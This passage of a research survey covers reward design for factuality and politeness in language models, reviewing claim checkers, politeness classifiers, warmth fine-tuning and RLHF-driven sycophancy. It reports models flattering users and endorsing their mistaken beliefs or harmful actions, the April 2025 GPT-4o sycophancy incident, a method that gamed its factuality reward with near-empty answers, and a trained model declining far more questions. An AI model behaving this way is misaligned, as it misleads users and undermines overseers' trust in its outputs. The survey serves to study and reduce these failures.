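The original version of VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, and checking those 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about 22 days. They ran many searches and checks at once, which cut the average to less than five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total.

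Li, Wang and colleagues found that VeriScore used an average of 33 searches and about 336,000 input tokens per answer. Their own reward used no searches and about 1,500 input tokens per answer, after 20 hours of preparation that later training runs can reuse. The all-or-nothing method also saves work because it compares the whole answer with the evidence in one pass.

To test VeriScore's reliability, two members of Amatya's team labelled the same 300 claims by hand. VeriScore matched their agreed labels 84% of the time. Where the two had independently given the same label, it was correct for roughly 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore penalises true claims more often than it accepts false ones, which could teach a model to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

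These errors matter most when the reward requires every claim to pass. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, an entirely true answer with 30 claims would pass only 21% of the time. This may be one reason Chen, Asai and colleagues look for contradictions in the whole answer instead of requiring support for each claim.

The result also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Extracting the claims is also unreliable. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

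### Whether the gains hold up

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the five methods, including FLAME and the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and tested the resulting models in the same way. On biographies, the untrained model's precision was 35.1%. FAITH scored highest, at 37.4%, but its biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims. Its training had rewarded very short answers, making it an extreme case of answer B, and its $F_1$ was the lowest of all.

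The three-part reward produced the only other significant gain, raising $F_1$ on biographies by 0.017 after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. The same model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, partly because it declined to answer many more questions. True but irrelevant claims appeared in about two fifths of long answers from every method except FAITH, and also in the untrained model's answers. Factuality training alone therefore doesn't explain these claims, although the three-part reward rose with their number.

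This is good evidence that the methods don't transfer easily to a new setup, but weaker evidence that they don't work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and updated only a small set of added parameters. They gave the three-part reward about a tenth of its original training. A longer run might have come closer to the published gain of 23 points.

Luo and colleagues' comparison suggests that the starting model also matters. They trained several models with the VeriScore reward and with the all-or-nothing reward. Neither reward changed Qwen3 8B's average $F_1$ by more than half a point, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported far fewer false claims with the same model. Both rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's average by more than six points.

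## How is politeness turned into a reward?

Developers can turn politeness into a reward by training a classifier on people's ratings and using it to score a model's answers. This worked as early as 2018, but a method without reinforcement learning did about as well. A prompt or a few examples can usually make a model generally polite. A reward is more useful for refusals and bad news, where what counts as polite depends on the situation. The scorer then has to take the situation into account, which the early classifiers didn't do.

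### What a politeness score measures

Most work on politeness starts from a theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They describe politeness as care for another person's face, the standing that a person claims in front of others. Face includes the wish to be liked and valued (positive face), which criticism threatens, and the wish to act freely (negative face), which requests threaten. A refusal threatens both, because it disappoints the person and blocks their plan.

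Speakers can reduce the threat with positive politeness, which builds the relationship through compliments, interest or thanks. They can also use negative politeness, which makes an imposition seem smaller through hedges, apologies or indirect wording. Sometimes neither is needed, such as in a warning about an oncoming car. The theory also predicts that people are less polite to those they have power over. The right wording therefore depends on the act and the relationship.

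The best-known labelled data come from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). They consist of 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, each two sentences long and ending in a question. Five raters in the United States scored each request with a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them. The researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale, then averaged the five scores for each request. These averages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

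The table shows the average score of the Wikipedia requests that contained each cue.

| Cue | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 |
| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
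| "Can" or "will" | "Can you" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| Insisting on facts | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 |

"Please" can make a request sound more polite or less polite, probably because it usually introduces an order when it starts a sentence. The raters agreed much more about the rudest and most polite requests than about those in between. For Wikipedia requests, all five raters chose the same side of the scale for 62% of the rudest quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters.

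Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the most polite quarter from the rudest. It was right 83.8% of the time on Wikipedia, close to the 86.7% that a new group of raters achieved. When they tested it on Stack Exchange, another English-language website, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for people.

### A classifier as the reward

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, used these ratings to make a chatbot more polite. Their starting point was a small neural network that had learned to continue film dialogue from about 245,000 short exchanges. They had no polite versions of the film lines for it to imitate. Instead, they trained a new classifier on the rated requests and used its probability that a reply was polite, $R$, as the reward. The loss was

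$$L = L_{\text{imitate}} - w\,(R - 0.5)\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first term is the usual loss for imitating the real film line. In the second, $y$ is a reply sampled from the model, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $w$ is the weight of the reward, which is set to 2. A reply with an $R$ of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.4, so training makes its words more probable. An $R$ of 0.2 gives −0.3, which makes them less probable. The imitation term keeps the replies close to ordinary dialogue, much as the KL penalty does.

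The researchers compared reinforcement learning with two other methods. The first, fusion, averages the chatbot's next-word probabilities with those of a second model trained only on polite film lines. The second adds a label to each conversation during training and scales it by the politeness classifier's score for the reply that follows. The chatbot learns which replies go with high or low scores, so the developer can later choose a score to control how polite its replies are.

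Two people rated each method's replies to 300 conversations from 1 to 5.

| Method | Politeness | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Label | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Reward | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Choice of ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 |

The label and the reward both made the chatbot more polite without significantly changing its quality, and they did not differ significantly in politeness. Fusion did worse, probably because its second model never saw the conversation. The program in the last row could only choose from ten phrases, such as "no problem" and "thanks for the answer". It had the highest politeness rating and the lowest quality, which shows how easily a system can be polite without giving a relevant reply.

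Niu and Bansal point out that a reward pushes a model in only one direction. Reversing the reward's sign would train a rude chatbot, but a single trained model can't offer both styles. The politeness label can be set to any level, and in a separate test, settings of 1, 0.5 and 0 produced average politeness ratings of 3.70, 3.15 and 1.19. Niu and Bansal suggest that reward training could be equally flexible if it added labels and rewarded replies that match them.

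The classifier was also fairly crude. It gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of only 0.10 and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" a score of 0.03. More data might fix such errors, but a deeper limitation was that the classifier scored the reply without seeing the conversation.

With a KL penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the best policy raises the probability of a reply that scores 0.9, relative to one that scores 0.1, by a factor of exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55. The factor is the same whether the user has asked for a recipe or reported a death. The model's earlier training may still favor replies that suit the occasion, but the reward doesn't help select them. Niu and Bansal saw a mild form of this problem in questions such as "What's your name?", where the natural answer is just the name.

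### Politeness as a side effect

A chatbot can also become more polite when no reward measures politeness. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people chat with a range of bots online, then trained new bots on about 45,000 of the recorded exchanges. Two of the eight rewards measured the user's reaction, through positive sentiment and laughter such as "ha" or "lol". Two measured how similar the bot's message was to the user's, and the other four rewarded the bot for asking questions, sounding positive and avoiding two kinds of repetition.

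After training, the researchers noticed that the bots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive. They then drew up lists of phrases, such as "no worries", "if you don't mind" and "have a great day", to measure the change. When a user asked one bot what was up, its reply wished them a great day and all the best.

The reward for sounding positive may explain much of this, since it directly favours cheerful wording. Bots trained to make users laugh became especially supportive and cheerful, which is better evidence that users' reactions matter. Friendly phrases seem to be an easy way to get a friendly reaction, and sycophancy can develop in the same way.

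Users rated the friendlier bots lower than the original chatbot. They scored each bot from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy. The original's ratings added up to 16.0, compared with 12.2 and 11.3 for the two main reward-trained versions. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the small dataset led these bots to repeat a narrow range of messages that had earned high rewards.

### How recent models differ from people

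Modern assistants can already produce the usual polite phrases, but they may choose the wrong kind of politeness. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models to write feedback on work such as a presentation. Each was told how good the work was and whether to be informative, kind or both. People relied less on hedges and indirect wording when the work was good, but the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept using them. A reader could easily mistake hedged praise for a lukewarm opinion.

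Yet other people preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons. The mix of politeness strategies also did not differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers. A reward model trained on these choices would therefore be unlikely to discourage the extra hedging.

Differences between cultures are harder to see in an overall rating. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested models on taarof, a Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals. If an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. Thanking the driver and leaving would be polite in many countries, but in this case the passenger would be taking a ritual offer literally.

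An ordinary politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Persian custom called for. When the situation called for taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, the five models tested scored between 34% and 42%, compared with 81.8% for native speakers and 42.3% for people with no Iranian background. Writing the prompts in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, so the model could already follow much of the custom but didn't do so in English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links such failures to mostly English training data, which make the direct style of English speakers the default.

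The tone that works best in a prompt may also vary by language. In *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), models answered best when English prompts were courteous or direct, Hindi prompts were deferential, and Spanish prompts were assertive. This is only indirect evidence about how a model should speak, because the study varied the politeness of the prompts, not of the models' answers.

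### Does politeness need a reward?

A generally polite manner probably doesn't require a reward. URIAL's prompt was enough to give base models an assistant's tone, and a small set of conversations made models warmer in an experiment at Oxford. Niu and Bansal's label method also needed no reward during training, though it needed a politeness classifier.

Developers can also adjust politeness while the model writes. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2013 requests to score how strongly each token is linked to polite, neutral or impolite writing. At each step, the method takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and selects the 50 that score highest for the chosen style. It then adds 1.5 to these tokens' logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

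With Llama 3.1 8B, the text matched the requested level of politeness 77.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% with prompting alone. However, the researchers used a base model without instruction tuning, which is a weak test of prompting, and GPT-4o was the judge. The method also favours the same words in every conversation, so it ignores context, much like a classifier that is given only the reply.

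The argument for a reward is stronger when politeness depends on context. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 532 examples of taarof and tested it on situations outside the training data. Imitating good answers improved its agreement with Persian expectations by 21.8%, while DPO, which also learns from bad answers, improved it by 42.3%. Training on a polite but wrong answer alongside the right one may help a model learn when a custom applies. These results support training on comparisons more than they support using a separate reward model. GPT-4 wrote some of the training answers and judged the results.

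### Refusals and bad news

Refusals need particular care because they always disappoint someone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each. Most models usually justified a refusal by saying that the request was wrong, which blames the user. They often suggested a safer alternative but showed little concern for the user's feelings. In a sample of 77 refusals checked by hand, none contained a hedge.

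This and the hedged praise that Zhao and Hawkins found suggest that assistants can be too cautious with good news and too blunt when they refuse. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. But if both patterns hold, rewarding hedges everywhere would improve refusals and make praise worse.

A reward can use different rules for different situations. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a reward that requires a short apology when a model simply refuses. When the user may be in distress, for example after asking about suicide, the apology must acknowledge how they feel. Threats and insults are unacceptable in both cases, and mentioning the safety policy counts against the answer.

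A score that only counts polite phrases can be badly wrong for refusals. Suppose a user whose mother has just died asks for a letter to her bank, written as though she had sent it. The table scores three possible refusals by adding up the 2013 averages for thanks, apologies, "please" and "could you". Those averages describe whole requests and were never meant as weights, so this scorer is deliberately simple.

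| Refusal | Phrases counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for your question. I'm sorry, but could you please choose another topic?" | Thanks, apology, "could you", "please" | 2.19 |
| "I'm sorry, but please find someone else to help you steal from a dead woman." | Apology, "please" | 0.85 |
| "I can't write as your mother, because the bank may treat that as fraud. This is one more task at a terrible time, so here is a letter in your own name that tells them she has died." | None | 0 |

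Most readers would probably rank the third refusal highest and the second lowest. The scorer rates the insulting second reply above the third, which is the only one that recognises the user's loss and helps with the problem. A good classifier would detect the accusation of theft in the second reply, but it could still rate the first reply above the third if its input didn't include the user's request. A judge who reads the whole conversation can see that the first reply ignores what has happened.

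Softening bad news can also make it less clear. If a presentation was poor, "it wasn't terrible" is kinder than "it was bad", but the speaker learns less from it. A reward for politeness alone can keep favouring softer wording after the message has become unclear, so the reward should also depend on whether the reader can tell what the news is.

A developer can start with a prompt and a few dozen examples of polite answers, including refusals and bad news. If the model's answers to difficult cases are then tactful only some of the time, it can learn which answers are tactful from judges' comparisons, provided the judges see the whole conversation and know the customs of the model's users.

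## What happens when a model is trained for politeness and factuality at once?

Training a model for warmth alone can make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad or has stated a false belief. Rewards based on people's approval can have the same effect, because people often rate agreement highly. Developers can reduce the conflict by scoring factuality separately and letting politeness count only when an answer is accurate enough. Early results with such rewards are encouraging, but they come from tasks where factuality competed with a goal other than politeness.

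### The Oxford warmth experiment

The most detailed test of training for warmth is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to sound warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy, then checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

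They then trained five existing assistants (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the warmer answers. They measured warmth with an automatic score that compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer. Most of the change came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

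The test questions came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other false stories). Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average of these increases is 6.8 points, and a regression that accounts for differences between models and question sets gives 7.43. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the relative increase was large, about 60% on average.

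The researchers also added a sentence to each question to express a feeling, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In other versions, the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
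| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* gives two models' answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

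Both the paper's summary and the university's announcement say that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, but the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four question sets. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though its charts show that the effect varied greatly. Averaged over the question sets, GPT-4o's error rate rose by less than 10 points under every condition, while Qwen 32B's rose by more than 20 under some. The 10-to-30-point range therefore seems to describe the combinations of model and question with the larger increases. A better estimate is about 7 points for a plain question and 11 or 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

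### Was warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

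Shorter answers explain little of the increase in errors. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The difference in length therefore accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

The most important check used the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. They made fewer errors than the warm versions in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*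 (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this check on only two models, without GPT-4o.

A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The largest losses were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when users stated false beliefs.

These results show what can happen when supervised training targets warmth alone and nothing rewards the models for staying accurate. The researchers suggest training for both goals together, or on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they tested neither approach.

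### A challenge to the result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the decline. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations. They also trained control models on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT answers, which the Oxford team had not done. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three question sets that both studies used to test factual knowledge.

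| Model | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the unchanged answers did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, probably because these old conversations differ from the test questions and from what the models had learned to do since.

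This result doesn't necessarily contradict the cold control, because the two checks compare different things. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold answers for the same conversations, so mainly the style differed. In the newer control, the writer changed too, because the unchanged answers came from early versions of ChatGPT. The newer study also used only small models and gave them a choice of answers on two of the three sets, whereas the Oxford models answered in their own words. The cold control is still good evidence that warm wording caused harm in its own setting, but the newer result is a reason not to blame warmth for every loss that follows fine-tuning.

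A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports a narrower version of the Oxford finding. They built 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks and had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer. The first version was warm throughout. The second was direct for mathematics and law, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support.

This time, warm training changed scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than two points. But it lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Llama fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek from 68% to 55%. With the tone suited to the task, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. Warm training seems to have affected the models' consistency under pressure more than their factual accuracy. MASK has only 125 questions, so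 the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Neither version fixed the models' tendency to agree with users. On questions about politics, philosophy and research, all the models still chose the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time. In a single preliminary run of reinforcement learning, a reward for empathy made a Qwen model more empathetic but weakened its factual recall and honesty. The reward also included terms for length and general quality, but none for factuality.

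### When approval becomes the reward

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to give answers higher scores for agreeing with the user.

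Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, and let $m_0$ be the same average over its correcting answers. At the optimum of RLHF, the probability of agreeing becomes

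$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore grows whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For example, if the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, agreement rises to 40% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 97% at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that never agrees with the false belief stays at zero, so firm knowledge in the starting model offers some protection. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate even if most score badly.

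Whether the reward favours agreement depends on how strongly people prefer it as well as how often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward difference between an agreeing and a correcting answer equals the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing one. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. Their average is about −0.28, so the reward favours correction on average even though judges leaned towards agreement in most pairs.

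For each of many factual questions, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the model became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others.

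Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from human judgements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found mixed and largely appropriate signals in preference data. It traced the pressure during training to the wording of the rubrics given to AI judges. It also cites an earlier comparison of four datasets in which the preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

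Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person already holds the mistaken belief. They have not tested this, but it would apply to ratings from chatbot users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such ratings in a GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

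OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This is the company's early assessment, and it did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time. The explanation is still plausible, because adding a term to a sum of rewards reduces the influence of the other terms unless the developer adjusts the weights.

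The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' approval.

### Why users approve of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such agreement affects people. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed a user's actions.

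People endorsed the action in 39% of 3,027 requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about deception, illegality and other harmful conduct.

The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points. If it were a relative increase, the models' affirmation rate on the advice questions would be only 58%, but it was about 87%. The abstract of an earlier version gave the figure as 50%.

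Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States compared answers that endorsed the user's behaviour with answers that disapproved of it. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict, with ratings of being in the right 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship 21% to 28% lower.

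People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. A reward based on these ratings would therefore have favoured the answers that left people more certain and less willing to apologise. The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic.

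One of the experiments also varied the tone of the answer. Whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from endorsing the user. This suggests that a model can disagree warmly without losing the benefit of disagreeing.

### Turning two scores into one

A developer who wants a model to be both polite and factual needs a rule for combining the scores for each. Suppose a claim checker scores factuality from 0 to 1, and a judge model scores politeness on the same scale. The model gives two answers to the same question. One is warm but partly wrong, and scores 0.9 for politeness and 0.5 for factuality. The other is curt but accurate, and scores 0.3 for politeness and 0.9 for factuality.

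The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If $w$ is the weight on factuality, $F$ the factuality score and $P$ the politeness score, the reward is

$$r = wF + (1-w)P$$

The warm answer scores $0.9 - 0.4w$ and the curt one $0.3 + 0.6w$, so the warm answer scores higher until factuality has 60% of the weight ($w = 0.6$). The table compares this rule with others.

| Rule | Warm, partly wrong | Curt, accurate |
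|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 50% on factuality | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, 60% on factuality | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Weighted sum, 70% on factuality | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Factuality × average of 1 and politeness | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Politeness, if factuality is at least 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the scores or taking the lower one favours the warm answer here. Both rules treat the two properties symmetrically, and the other answer's politeness score of 0.3 is lower than the warm answer's factuality score of 0.5. The sixth rule adapts a formula from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that multiplies a correctness score by a sum including a fixed credit. An accurate answer then earns some credit even if it is rude, and politeness adds to the score only if the answer is accurate.

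Small changes to the reward weights can have large effects. At a factuality weight of 0.55, the warm answer's reward is only 0.05 higher than the curt answer's. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the best policy multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the curt one by exp(0.05/0.02), or about 12. At a weight of 0.65, the odds shift by the same factor towards the curt answer.

The stated weights may also differ from how much each score actually affects the result. If most answers have similar factuality scores but very different politeness scores, politeness will decide most comparisons even at a low weight. *CONCUR* (2026) explains that a method called GDPO addresses this by putting each score on a common scale within the group of answers to a prompt. In a group of only these two answers, each score becomes +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, and the weight at which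 they tie moves from 60% to 50%.

If the model sometimes writes a third answer that is both polite and accurate, training under any of these rules need not favor a rude answer or a false one. An answer that scores 0.8 for politeness and 0.9 for factuality beats the warm answer at any factuality weight above 20%, and it always beats the curt one. The reward can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so a few demonstrations of tactful correction may help more than a careful choice of weights.

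### Requiring accuracy first

A threshold makes politeness count only if an answer is accurate enough. A threshold of 0.8 excludes the warm answer in the example. The right level depends on how reliable the factuality score is, because a checker that wrongly rejects one true claim can push an answer just below the threshold and exclude it.

Softer versions avoid this sudden loss. In *CONCUR*, secondary scores count in full once the main score reaches one half, and below that they are capped at the main score. In the example, the warm answer's politeness would count in full because its factuality is exactly 0.5. With equal weights, its total would be 1.4 and the curt answer's would be 1.2. If the warm answer's factuality were 0.4, its politeness would also count as only 0.4, and its total would fall to 0.8.

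In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared a weighted sum of scores with a gated reward. They trained a Qwen model to write search answers for the Chinese platform RedNote. They divided their scores into basic requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, and qualities that users like, such as richness and usability. The gated reward multiplies a geometric mean of the first group by a weighted average of the second.

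| Training | Factual grounding | Basic quality | Format | Use of evidence | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.581 | 0.794 |
| Weighted sum | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.586 | 0.860 |
| Gated reward | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.709 | 0.910 |

The gate did better on four of these five measures and slightly worse on basic quality. The researchers say the weighted sum raised some scores at the expense of the basic requirements. Its final scores don't show this, since all three basic measures ended above their starting points, but the gate made larger gains on both the basic requirements and the other measures. The same system supplied both the reward and these scores. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, human experts also preferred the gated model.

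In a live test, the gated model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% compared with the version trained on demonstrations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues did not report a live comparison with the weighted sum. Although it is called a gate, their method multiplies scores and has no fixed threshold, so it would still favour the warm answer in the example.

*FACES* (2026), which trains a model for emotional support, gives a related reason not to add all the scores together. A model could get a high total for understanding a user's feelings while giving a poor reply. But multiplying them all would let an error in any one score distort the whole reward. *FACES* therefore combines the scores for understanding first, and limits the total by the scores for strategy and the final response.

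*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to reward behaviour such as politeness only when the answer is correct, instead of adjusting the reward weights again. It reports that a gate of this kind stopped a model from raising its reward while its answers got worse. But if almost no answers are correct, too few are rewarded for the model to learn politeness. In that case, the guide recommends starting with demonstrations, partial credit or easier tasks.

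### A constraint with a learned price

Another approach sets a minimum for factuality and lets training find the weight. The goal is to make politeness as high as possible while keeping average factuality at 0.8 or more. The reward becomes

$$r = P + \lambda\,(F - 0.8)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of falling short. After each batch, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if average factuality is below 0.8 and lowers it, though never below zero, if factuality is above. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets up such a scheme for helpfulness and harmlessness, with people judging the two in separate comparisons.

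In the example, the answers tie when $\lambda$, the weight on factuality, is 1.5. Politeness has a weight of 1, so factuality gets 60% of the total, the same balance as before. The developer now only has to decide how much accuracy is enough, rather than guess $\lambda$.

However, the constraint applies to the average, so a model with only these two answers could meet the target while giving the warm, partly wrong one a quarter of the time. For medical advice, a threshold on each answer would be safer.

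Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for sycophancy that stops training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. The smallest such penalty is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, subtracted from the reward of an agreeing answer whenever $m_1 > m_0$. In the earlier case, where agreement scored 0.5 too high, the penalty is exactly 0.5.

They have proved that this method changes the RLHF policy as little as possible, but have not trained a model with it. The method also needs a program that can detect agreement reliably, including soft endorsement, and can determine when the user is wrong, so that the penalty doesn't discourage agreement with users who are right.

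### Merging models and choosing a level

Developers can also train one model for factuality and another for politeness, starting from the same parameters, and then average their parameters. With 60% of the weight on the factual model, a parameter that is 0.10 in that model and 0.20 in the polite one becomes 0.14. Developers can change the mix without further training, but they need to test each one because the averaged model may not balance the two behaviors.

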